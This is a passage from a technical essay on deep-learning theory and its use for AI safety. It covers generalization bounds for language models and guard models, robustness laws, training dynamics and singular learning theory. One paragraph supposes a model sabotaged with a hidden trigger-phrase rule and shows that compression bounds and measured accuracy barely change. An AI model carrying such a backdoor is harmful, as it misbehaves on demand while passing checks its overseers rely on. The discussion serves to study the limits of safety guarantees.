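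Better measures of capacity don't solve the problem. The best known is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that an architecture can label in every possible way. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) recounts that Zhang and colleagues found in 2017 that ordinary deep networks can easily fit random labels. With ten classes, a network that has memorised random labels makes no mistakes on its training data and is wrong 90% of the time on new data with random labels. A capacity bound that covers every network of that architecture and every way of labelling the data must therefore allow for a gap of 90 percentage points between training and test error.

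However, gradient descent doesn't produce arbitrary functions, because it has an implicit bias. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, proved that uniform convergence can fail even when it covers only the networks that gradient descent outputs. In their examples, these networks all have a test error below some small $\epsilon$, but uniform convergence still gives a bound larger than $1-\epsilon$.

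A small linear example shows how this can happen. Each input has one signal coordinate, equal to 0.07 times its label of +1 or −1, and 10,000 coordinates of random noise with a total length of about 1. Starting from zero weights, one gradient step on 100 examples in effect multiplies each example by its label and adds up the results. On a new input, the resulting classifier's score averages 0.5 in the direction of the correct label and varies randomly by about 0.1, so its sign is almost never wrong. On a training input, the average is 1.5 because the weights also contain that input's own noise.

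If we keep the signal in each training input but reverse the sign of its noise, the memorised noise counts against the right answer, the average score becomes −0.5, and the classifier gets all 100 examples wrong. Positive and negative noise are equally likely, so the reversed dataset was just as likely to occur as the original. A uniform bound over gradient descent's outputs therefore has to cover this classifier on the reversed dataset, where its measured error is 100% although its true error is close to zero.

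The theorem concerns two-sided bounds, which limit the gap between measured and true error in both directions. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a thesis that develops the argument, adds that uniform convergence may still work when training includes an explicit penalty such as weight decay, which keeps the weights small.

### Charging for description length

Compression bounds avoid treating all functions alike. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, state the basic version as

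$$R\le\hat R+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{B\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $R$ and $\hat R$ are the network's average loss on new examples and on the $n$ training examples. $\Delta$ is the gap between the largest and smallest possible loss, which is 1 for an error rate. $B$ is the number of bits needed to describe the network in a code fixed before anyone saw the data. $\delta$ is again the probability that the bound fails.

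The proof changes how the previous argument divides the permitted failure probability $\delta$ among the functions. Uniform convergence gives each of the $N$ functions an equal share, $\delta/N$, while a compression bound gives a function with a $B$-bit description the share $\delta\,2^{-B}$. If no description is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most $\delta$, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the formula. The bound is useful for a network that fits its data and has a short description, however many functions its architecture can represent.

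This is a special case of PAC-Bayes theory, which covers networks drawn at random from a probability distribution. The general bounds replace the description length with a measure of how far that distribution is from a prior, another distribution over networks, chosen without using the data.

The formula holds whatever procedure produced the network, so developers can use it without a theory of training. But they can't tell how short the description will be until they have trained the network, so in practice they get a guarantee for the network only after training it.

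### Bounds for language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models. They counted each document as one example, which required such extreme compression that the models wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted each token as one example instead. With 1.2 trillion tokens, they obtained non-vacuous bounds for public LLaMA2 models of ordinary quality after rounding each weight to two bits.

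The bound limits the average surprise per token, measured in bits as $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. Guessing evenly among 32,000 tokens gives 14.97 bits. The bound for the 7-billion-parameter model is 4.28 bits, which corresponds to guessing evenly among about 19 tokens.

The table gives this result and others for comparison.

| Model | Quantity | Guaranteed value | For comparison |
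|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters | next-token loss | at most 4.28 bits | 14.97 for guessing |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion parameters | next-token loss | at most 6.39 bits | 14.97 for guessing |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | next-token loss | at most 13.60 bits | 17.97 for guessing |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B), adapted on 300,567 examples | wrong safety verdicts | at most 22.6% | 21.3% on test data |
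| Llama Guard 3 (1B), adapted on 792 examples | wrong safety verdicts | at most 39.4% | 20.4% on test data |

The LLaMA2 bounds average over the contexts in the dataset, with a hypothetical new next token drawn after each one. Lotfi and colleagues state that the bounds don't cover data with different contexts, and a user's new prompt is a different context.

The larger LLaMA2 model has the weaker bound because its description is longer. At two bits per parameter, the square root in the formula is about 0.06 for the smaller model and 0.20 for the larger one. But language models generally improve with size. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, obtained a bound that better matches this trend by studying models whose training data grow in proportion to their size, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their bound also accounts for how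 much the loss varies between tokens, and this variation falls as models grow. In a typical case, they calculate a guaranteed loss about 2.6 bits per token above the training loss, which is itself about 2.9.

Qiu and colleagues then found much shorter descriptions. In their method, a student network generates candidate training texts, and a teacher network selects among them so that the chosen texts follow the teacher's distribution. Anyone with the same random seed can regenerate the candidates, so the description only has to record which ones the teacher selected. This takes few bits when the two networks nearly agree. For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, the description comes to around one bit per parameter and grows more slowly than the network, so the bound tightens as the network gets larger. The bound applies to the student, not to the teacher or to any model trained in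 the usual way.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by counting internal features instead of parameters. This method produced the Gemma figure in the table, which beats guessing but is more than twice the model's measured loss of 6.43 bits.

The tightest results are for fine-tuning, because the formula then counts only the bits needed to describe the change to a fixed pretrained model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on tasks whose answers a program can check. They first trained a teacher without limiting its description length, then trained a student to imitate it by adjusting only 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values, which take roughly 9,000 bits to describe. For their 456,285 mathematics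 problems, the basic formula gives a margin of about eight percentage points. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above that of the original model.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, applied the idea to guard models, which decide whether another model's output is safe. They bound how often a guard is mistaken, judged against labelled examples, whereas the guarantee in the previous section limits only how often a guard flags a response. Their smallest adaptation of an 8-billion-parameter guard takes only 80 bits to describe, two for each of 32 layers and 16 for a shared scale. With 792 examples, this adds about 20 percentage points to the measured error in the basic formula. LoRA,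 a standard method of fine-tuning, takes at least 800,000 bits, which adds 96 points even with 300,567 examples.

Even a prompt can be too long for this method to give a useful bound. Describing 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 780 bits, and with 100 examples the margin would be about 165 percentage points. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) therefore uses more informative priors, which can give a plausible prompt a shorter description than a random string of tokens.

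All the fine-tuning bounds assume that nobody used the examples to produce the pretrained model. Developers pretrain language models on huge collections of public text, which may well include public mathematics problems. If they do, the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

A plain test set can also give tighter bounds than compression does. Lamb and colleagues found that this happened once they held out about 10% of the examples in the two smallest datasets, or 1% in a larger one. On the largest dataset, the two kinds of bound stayed within three points of each other. Compression bounds are therefore most useful when labelled examples are too scarce to set aside. They also help to explain why large networks don't simply memorise, which a test set can't do.

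### What robustness costs

Statistical theory can also show how much data or how many parameters robustness requires. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. Their setting is a mixture of Gaussian distributions, with an attacker who can change every coordinate of an input by a small amount. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), robust learning in this setting takes at least order $\sqrt d$ times as many examples, where $d$ is the number of coordinates.

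Suppose the two classes have averages of +1 and −1 in each of 3,072 coordinates, and each coordinate has random noise with a standard deviation of 3. A simple learner averages its training examples, each multiplied by its label, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. One example is enough for almost perfect accuracy on new inputs, because the small signals in thousands of coordinates add up. But the weights also contain that example's noise, so an attacker can flip about half of the predictions by changing every coordinate by 0.4 in the worst direction. After nine examples, most of the noise has averaged out, and the same attack almost never works.

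The number of examples needed to remove the noise grows with its variance. A single example is enough for ordinary accuracy until the standard deviation approaches $d^{1/4}$. The variance is then about $\sqrt d$, which is where the factor comes from. For 3,072 coordinates, $\sqrt d$ is about 55. The result shows that high ordinary accuracy is weak evidence that the training set was large enough for robustness, though it doesn't show that photographs behave like Gaussian clouds.

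Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, found a similar cost in parameters. They considered functions that fit $n$ noisy data points in $d$ dimensions more closely than the noise would allow a perfect predictor to do, which means that the functions have partly memorised the noise. A function of this kind with $p$ parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order

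$$L\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The units are such that a typical input has a length of about 1.

With one parameter per data point and $d=3{,}072$, the size of a small colour picture, this gives $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. If the function's outputs lie between −1 and 1 and their sign decides the class, the Lipschitz certificate has a radius of at most $1/55$, or about 2% of the length of a typical input. To bring the Lipschitz constant down to order 1, the network would need about $nd$ parameters, which is about 154 million for the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10.

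The proof is another counting argument. Suppose the labels are coin flips between 0 and 1. For the distributions that Bubeck and Sellke consider, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ takes one of the two values with probability below roughly $e^{-d/L^2}$. About half of the labels require this rare value, so the chance that a given function fits all $n$ labels is roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent about $e^p$ distinguishable functions. For any of them to fit the labels, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, and rearranging this gives the law.

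The law has several conditions:

- The labels must contain real noise, and the function must fit them below the noise level. A network that stops short of memorising the noise can escape the law.
- The parameters must have a limited size, and the function must change smoothly as they change.
- The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. Under isoperimetry, any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant on most inputs. Gaussian distributions have this property.

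*The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that the isoperimetry condition is needed because Hoeffding's inequality alone is too weak to rule out functions with Lipschitz constants well above 1. Real images probably vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, which would make the required constant smaller. Other papers change the conditions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) drops the limit on weight size for shallow networks, and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) treats a broad family of input distributions that includes the Gaussian.

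The law gives only a necessary condition. The proof does not show that gradient descent will find a smooth function when one exists, so a network with $nd$ parameters can still be fragile.

### The dispute over inputs from elsewhere

Researchers disagree about whether any of this theory helps with inputs unlike the training data. The results above include non-vacuous bounds for deep networks, which answers sceptics' earlier objection that every published bound was vacuous. Their better argument is that even a tight bound doesn't cover inputs unlike the training data. AISI argues that average-case reasoning can't give high assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare but unsafe states, and that once inputs change, a model's behaviour depends more on its inductive biases than on its training loss.

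Suppose someone adds a rule to the fine-tuned mathematics model that makes it misbehave whenever the input contains a certain phrase that appears nowhere in the data. If describing the rule takes 1,000 bits, the margin in the compression bound rises from about 8.3 to 8.7 points, and the measured accuracy doesn't change. The bound is still correct, because the phrase is rare in the source, but it is almost the same for the sabotaged model as for the original.

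Defenders can reply that the theory extends to new distributions once someone states how they relate to the old one. If no kind of input becomes more than $k$ times as common, the error can't grow by more than a factor of $k$. For the driving system with a 2% error, doubling the frequency of every rare condition would leave the error at no more than 4%. But if snow goes from 1% of pictures to half of them, $k$ is 50 and the limit is 100%. No finite $k$ exists for an attacker's input that never occurs in the original source.

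Labelled examples from the new distribution also help. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for this case, which has no description-length term because the network was chosen without those examples. The bound is essentially a new held-out test, and developers can run it only after they know what the new inputs look like.

A more optimistic argument is that a network that fits a huge dataset with a short description must have found real regularities, which often hold elsewhere. Lotfi and colleagues found some evidence for this. They estimated the quantity they bound for GPT-2 models of different sizes, and it had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. But a correlation across a few related models doesn't guarantee anything about the next one, and a short rule can be the wrong rule. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, a rule that detects grass may have a shorter description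 than one that detects cows.

A robustness guarantee against one kind of change doesn't automatically cover another. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a guarantee may depend on a model of the attacker, which natural distribution shift need not fit. For instance, a certificate for small pixel changes doesn't cover the changes that snow makes to an image.

The sceptics are right about existing bounds, none of which limits errors on arbitrary new inputs. Many functions fit the data, and the optimists' case depends on which of them gradient descent tends to find. That can't be inferred from a bound that holds for any training procedure.

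## How much of gradient-descent training can theory now predict?

Theory can now predict the whole course of training for some very simple networks. For realistic networks, it can approximate a few overall quantities, such as the average loss, but it can't yet predict which of the many functions that fit the data a training run will produce. The exact results concern simplified or infinitely wide networks.

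### Two weights and no ReLU

The smallest network that shows how layers interact has one weight in each of two layers and no ReLU, so it computes $f(x)=b\,a\,x$. Suppose the right answer is always $s\,x$, where $s$ is the strength of the pattern. The network has learned the pattern once the product $u=ab$ equals $s$. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss is $\tfrac12(s-ab)^2$, and gradient descent with very small steps follows

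$$\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab),$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. If the two weights start equal they stay equal, and their product obeys

$$\frac{du}{dt}=(a^2+b^2)(s-u)=2u\,(s-u).$$

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this equation. The time the product takes to grow from $u_0$ to $u$ is

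$$t=\frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{u\,(s-u_0)}{u_0\,(s-u)}.$$

With many inputs and outputs, the training data contain many such patterns, or directions, of different strengths. Under suitable conditions, each direction follows its own copy of the equation. Starting from $u_0=0.001$, the network learns half of a direction of strength 1 by time $\tfrac12\ln 999\approx3.5$, and half of one of strength 0.1 by time $5\ln 99\approx23$. With a learning rate of 0.01, these times correspond to about 350 and 2,300 steps.

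| Time | Share learned of strength 1 | Share learned of strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.5% |
| 3.5 | 52% | 2% |
| 5 | 96% | 3% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 7% |
| 23 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 97% |

The network learns the strong pattern first because it has two layers. A single weight $w$ would follow $dw/dt=s-w$, and starting from zero it would be halfway to its final value at time 0.7, whatever the strength $s$. With two layers, each weight's speed depends on the size of the other, so their product grows slowly while it is small, at a rate set by $s$. If engineers stop training at time 10, the network will have learned the strong pattern and almost none of the weak one, an implicit bias that follows from the training rule alone.

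The solution assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and initial weights that line up with the directions in the data. Saxe and colleagues found that it was still a reasonable approximation for linear networks with small random initial weights. It also roughly matched a nonlinear network on the same task, though they warn that this probably depends on the problem. In their survey and manifesto *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) report that nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions first. But a linear network can only compute linear functions, however many layers it has, so other theories are needed for networks with ReLUs.

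### The neural tangent kernel

A gradient step on one training example also changes the network's output on other inputs. If the error on example $x'$ is $r'$, a small step changes the output at $x$ by about $\eta\,K(x,x')\,r'$, where

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

$K$ is the neural tangent kernel. If it stayed fixed, training a network would be as easy to analyse as fitting a straight line, but it normally changes as the weights change. In the two-weight network, $K(1,1)=a^2+b^2$, and this grows from 0.002 to 2 as the network learns a pattern of strength 1. If the kernel were frozen at its initial value, the predicted half-learning time would be about 350 instead of 3.5.

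Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that the kernel does stay fixed in a network of infinite width, given the usual scale of initial weights. A wide version of the same network makes this plausible:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i b_i\,x,$$

where the weights start at random values of typical size 1. To change the output at $x=1$ by 1, each weight has to move by only about $1/(2\sqrt n)$. For 10,000 neurons, that is 0.005. The kernel is an average over all the neurons, so it barely changes, even though thousands of tiny movements add up to a new function.

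With squared error and small steps, theorists can then write down the function that training produces and accurately predict its average test error from the structure of the data. They have also used the kernel to build robustness certificates, which the next section covers.

The drawback is that the network's features stay fixed. Features are quantities a network computes internally from its input, such as whether a picture contains an edge. Real networks learn their features during training, so fixed-kernel theory often overestimates how many examples they need. As Zhao notes, a theorem for this regime can explain why training converges without explaining how features form. The theory may suit fine-tuning better, because there is some evidence that the kernel changes little when developers fine-tune a language model.

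### Limits in which features change

If we replace $1/\sqrt n$ with $1/n$ in the formula and raise the learning rate to match, we get a different infinite-width network. Each neuron contributes so little that every weight must move by roughly half its typical size to change the output by 1, however large $n$ is. The features therefore change even at infinite width.

Networks of ordinary width show the same contrast. In an experiment by Chizat and colleagues, which Simon and colleagues reproduce, a 200-neuron network learns to imitate a three-neuron one. When a constant multiplier makes the larger network's output small, its neurons grow and cluster around the directions of the three neurons it is imitating. When the multiplier is 300 times larger, its neurons hardly move, although the loss still falls. Theorists call the first regime "rich" and the second "lazy".

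In the rich limit, a theory can follow the distribution of neurons instead of each one separately, but there is no general way to solve the resulting equations. Exact results exist for special cases, such as Gaussian inputs where the right answer depends on only a few directions in the input. In that setting, networks that learn features provably need fewer examples than kernel methods. At infinite depth, two ways of scaling the layers lead transformers to qualitatively different solutions, and it is unclear which limit matters more. Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has proved what they call the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that practical networks behave like approximations to infinite ones.

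### Scaling laws

Some of the most useful predictions about large networks began as measurements. As developers add training data, the test loss of a language model falls roughly as

$$L(P)\approx L_\infty+C\,P^{-\alpha},$$

where $P$ is the number of training tokens. Similar power laws hold for the number of parameters and the amount of computation. Developers fit these curves to small training runs and use them to plan large ones. But a fitted curve doesn't explain its own exponent, so it gives no warning of when the trend might break.

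Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate $\alpha$ from two properties of the text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance $n$ between them, which is roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. Random sampling error in a dataset of $P$ tokens is about $P^{-1/2}$, so the data reveal correlations only up to a distance of about

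$$n^*=P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

The second property is how much a longer context helps. The uncertainty that remains about the next token, even for a perfect predictor, falls towards its minimum as $n^{-\gamma}$. If the network quickly learns to use all the context within $n^*$, its excess loss is about $(n^*)^{-\gamma}$, which gives

$$\alpha=\frac{\gamma}{2\beta}.$$

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by AI, the measured values are $\gamma=0.325$ and $\beta=0.88$, so $\alpha$ should be $0.185\pm0.013$. For a set of Wikipedia articles, it should be $0.141\pm0.025$. Cagnetta and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, and the loss curves matched both predictions within the margin of error. The margins still matter for planning, because halving the excess loss on the Wikipedia articles should take about 140 times as much data but could take anywhere from 65 to 390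 times as much.

The prediction also depends partly on training. Counting every long context in a dataset is infeasible, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of trained networks. Different architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that $\gamma$ is a property of the text. The experiments covered correlations over a few tens of tokens, whereas frontier models train on trillions of tokens and can use contexts of more than 100,000.

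Other researchers dispute what sets the exponents. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that general features of the architecture and data determine them, and that the details of a dataset change only the coefficient $C$. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) reports a data exponent of one third for both plain stochastic gradient descent and Adam, a popular variant that rescales the step for each weight. Cagnetta and colleagues' exponents are well below one third and should vary with the text, so the two accounts conflict unless they describe different regimes.

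Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found that the choice of optimizer can greatly change how quickly loss falls as a model grows. In a simplified model with fixed random features, the exponent for model size was 0.12 with gradient descent and 0.31 with a method that corrects for curvature. Halving the loss would take a model about 320 times as large in the first case and about 9 times as large in the second. They leave open whether this carries over to large language models. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) adds that preprocessing the data can change the exponent, and that the power-law form may partly be an artefact of how researchers fit the curves. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), rigorous proofs so far cover shallow networks that learn features, but not transformers.

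Even an exact scaling law would predict only the average loss, not which inputs a network gets wrong.

### The edge of stability

Other work predicts the path the weights take. The key quantity is the sharpness $S$, the greatest curvature of the loss in any direction around the current weights. For a bowl-shaped loss $\tfrac12Sx^2$, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta S$, so $x$ shrinks if $S$ is below $2/\eta$ and grows if $S$ is above it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold is 20. A sharpness of 19 gives a factor of −0.9, so $x$ changes sign at each step but shrinks, while a sharpness of 21 gives −1.1, so $x$ changes sign and grows.

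In practice, the sharpness usually rises to this threshold and then hovers there, at what researchers call the edge of stability. Classical theory assumed that training works because the sharpness stays below the threshold. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a small vision transformer trained with a learning rate of 0.01. When the sharpness reached 200 at around step 2,900, the weights began to oscillate and the training loss briefly rose. Then the sharpness dropped and the oscillation died down. Similar episodes recurred for the rest of training.

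The two-weight network shows how an oscillation can reduce sharpness. At any solution with $ab=1$, the sharpness is $a^2+b^2$. It is 2 when both weights equal 1, and about 9.1 when $a=3$ and $b=\tfrac13$. With $\eta=0.25$ the threshold is 8, so training can't settle at the second solution. Each step also changes the imbalance between the weights by an exact factor:

$$a^2-b^2\;\longrightarrow\;(a^2-b^2)\,(1-\eta^2r^2),$$

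where $r=1-ab$ is the current error. As the oscillation grows, so does $r$, and the weights become more equal until the sharpness is below the threshold again.

For networks in general, Cohen and colleagues average over the oscillations and obtain a smooth path they call the central flow. When the weights oscillate in one direction, it is

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\left[\nabla L(w)+\tfrac12\sigma^2(t)\,\nabla S(w)\right].$$

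The first term reduces the loss and the second reduces the sharpness. The size of the oscillation, $\sigma^2$, is the one value that keeps the sharpness at $2/\eta$. In experiments on several practical architectures, this path closely matched the smoothed loss curve and the weights over long stretches of training. The usual smooth approximation, which omits the second term, drifted away once the oscillations began.

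The theory covers training that uses the whole dataset at every step, whereas large models train on small random batches. Its derivation is heuristic, and it doesn't explain why the sharpness rises. Following the central flow also requires computing the gradient of the loss all along the path, so it explains a training run but isn't a faster way to get the result. The sharpness also doesn't determine what a network does, since the sharp and flat solutions in the two-weight example compute the same function.

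### Moving settings from small models to large ones

The clearest practical use of infinite-width theory has been in choosing learning rates. The best learning rate usually changes with model size, and searching for it on a large model takes a lot of compute. The Maximal Update Parametrization, or µP, is a set of scaling rules derived from the rich limit. Developers find the best learning rate on a small model and use µP to calculate the rate for a wider one. In tests by Yang and colleagues on transformers of different widths, the best base rate stayed nearly constant under µP but shifted steadily without it. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several openly documented language models that used variants of µP, and reports hints of similar methods in some commercial ones.

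µP is based on a difference between a layer's random initial weights and the updates to them. The initial weights are unrelated to the layer's inputs, so their contributions to the output mostly cancel, whereas the updates are built from the inputs, so their contributions add up. In a layer with $C$ inputs, an update therefore has about $\sqrt C$ times as much effect on the output as its size relative to the weights would suggest. With 10,000 inputs, changing the weights by 1% can change the output by 100%. In a layer four times as wide, the factor doubles, so relative updates should be half as large. For Adam, that means dividing the learning rate by four.

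Kosson and colleagues measured this factor while training language models and found that it soon drops to about 1 at every width. For most of training, then, the relative updates should be the same size in narrow and wide networks, which contradicts µP. The method still works because developers combine it with a form of weight decay that gradually cancels µP's adjustment, leaving only a gentler start to training. Kosson and colleagues got most of the same benefit by raising the learning rate more slowly at the beginning. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also reports that µP helps mainly in the early stages.

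The theory led to a useful rule, even though its assumptions fail for most of the training run. That may not matter to an engineer who only wants a good learning rate, but a safety guarantee that depended on the same assumptions would be invalid.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory deals more directly with which solutions learning favors. Sumio Watanabe developed it for Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights according to how well it fits the data. The total probability of a region of settings depends on how well the best setting fits and how many nearby settings fit almost as well.

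The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures the second factor. If a single weight $w$ has loss $w^2$, the values of $w$ with a loss below 0.0001 form an interval of width 0.02. If the loss is $w^4$, the interval is ten times as wide. For a loss below $\epsilon$, the widths are $2\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, and the exponents $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac14$ are the values of $\lambda$. A lower $\lambda$ means a broader basin and, in this theory, a simpler solution.

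After $n$ examples, the learner prefers the region with the lowest value of

$$n\,\ell+\lambda\ln n,$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss at the region's best point. Suppose an accurate solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but its $\lambda$ is higher by 10. The learner prefers the simple solution as long as $0.01\,n<10\ln n$, which is true up to about 9,100 examples. Only with more data does it switch to the accurate one.

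*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to argue that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want, requires a theory of how data shape a network's internal structure. Most alignment methods change the training data, for instance by adding examples of good behaviour or human ratings of answers. The data affect the shape of the loss, which affects the structure that forms inside the network, and that structure determines how the network behaves on new inputs. Because many different networks fit the same data, tests on similar data can't reveal which structure has formed. If good behaviour is complicated, with many exceptions, training may settle on a simpler rule that nearly always gives the same answers, even when the data would favour the right rule in the long run.

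The main weakness in this argument is that gradient descent isn't Bayesian learning and doesn't necessarily find the weights that the formula favours. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment in which the two behaved alike. Carroll and colleagues trained small transformers to solve regression problems. The networks first approached a simple solution that worked on new problems, then moved to a more complex one that had memorised the training problems. A preference for simplicity can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the intended behaviour is the simpler option.

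Some object that trial and error will be enough, as it has been for making AI more capable. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that engineers also built early steam engines by trial and error, but needed thermodynamics once higher pressures began to cause fatal accidents. Another objection is that networks are too complicated to understand. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that researchers have already found interpretable structure inside large language models, but concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

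Even so, their argument doesn't prove that alignment needs a theory of training. Researchers can examine the structure inside a finished network without being able to explain how it formed, and a monitor like the car monitor described earlier limits the damage without examining the network.

### The case for a "learning mechanics"

Simon and colleagues argue that these scattered results are the beginnings of a single science, which they call learning mechanics. They compare solvable networks to the simple systems physicists use to build intuition, and infinite width to the huge numbers of molecules that make a gas's behaviour predictable. They compare scaling laws and the edge of stability to the empirical laws of gases and planets, which physicists discovered before they could explain them. µP shows that theorists can study training settings separately from everything else.

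Their remaining evidence is that different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations also become more similar to those of vision models. If this holds generally, a theory could ignore many details of individual training runs. But Simon and colleagues caution that the amount of similarity depends on how researchers measure it.

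They describe the emerging theory as favouring "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds". Average-case predictions are a sensible choice for explaining loss curves, but a robustness guarantee also has to cover inputs too rare to affect an average, like the trigger phrase in the previous section. They also expect the theory to fail for some small or handcrafted systems, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of typical ones. A system trained on sabotaged data could well be one of these exceptions.

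Simon and colleagues list rigorous foundations for AI safety among their goals. They expect the theory to identify which quantities matter in a large model, so that regulators have something definite to refer to, and to support mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside trained networks. For example, interpretability researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a single direction in a network's internal activity, and the theory might establish when this is true.

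### Doubts about the programme

Critics accept that such a theory will probably emerge, but doubt that it will be broad or useful enough to deserve the title "a scientific theory of deep learning". Most of the work so far explains what experimenters already knew. µP is the main practical success, but engineers could have found its rules by experiment or with a much simpler model. Researchers in learning mechanics also don't try to identify which algorithm a particular network has learned, which is what a safety auditor would most like to know.

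Simon and colleagues reply that theories of individual parts can be useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole. Besides µP, they point to new optimizers and to methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. They agree that a theory at this level won't describe a model's goals or personality. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a network's behaviour to psychology. The analogy partly supports the critics, since physics has not let anyone predict what a person will do.

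They answer the objection that decades of effort have produced no theory by arguing that modern networks are recent, that researchers can measure every weight and every training step, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it isn't evidence that a theory will arrive soon.

Simon and colleagues think that researchers need to study both the data and how networks learn from it, and the results above support them. Some sceptics would study only the data, because sophisticated theories of learning have explained so little about frontier models that they think the important structure must lie in the data. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula uses only statistics of the text, but it also assumes that the network quickly learns to use the context available to it, and they expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods.

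A final objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that human scientists will make the breakthroughs with AI's help. That forecast is uncertain, given what AI systems can already prove. They also reply that, whoever finds the theory, people will need one they can follow if they want to oversee AI systems without relying on those systems to police themselves.

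## Can robustness be predicted before training starts?

Theorists can predict before training starts whether a trained network will be robust, but only for a few simplified networks and datasets. They predict that ordinary two-layer ReLU networks trained on clustered data will be fragile, even though robust networks with the same architecture exist. Other results are more encouraging, but each depends on strong assumptions about the data, the starting weights or the network's width.

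### The margin that training maximises

The predictions of fragility start from a theorem by Lyu and Li, extended by Ji and Telgarsky, about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The theorem covers two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and networks in which multiplying every weight and bias by a constant multiplies the score by a fixed power of that constant. Two-layer ReLU networks have this property, since doubling $\theta$ quadruples the score. The predicted class is the sign of the score, so it depends only on the direction of $\theta$.

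The usual losses, such as $e^{-y f_\theta(x)}$, never reach zero. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, gradient flow can always reduce the loss further by making the weights larger, so they grow without limit while their direction settles down. According to the theorem, the direction approaches a stationary point of this problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every training example } i.$$

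Finding the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 amounts to fixing the size of the weights and maximizing the lowest score, which is the margin in weight space. A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be even a local minimum.

For a linear classifier $w\cdot x$, an example with a score of 1 lies at a distance of $1/\|w\|$ from the decision boundary. The smallest weights therefore give the widest margin in input space, which is the radius that a certificate would cover. The same may not hold for networks with more layers.

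### Small weights, small radius

A small dataset shows why that expectation fails. Take 200 training examples, where example $i$ has a 1 in coordinate $i$ and zeros everywhere else. The first 100 are positive and the rest negative. One network that fits them has a single neuron for each class:

$$A(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+\dots+x_{100})-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_{101}+\dots+x_{200}).$$

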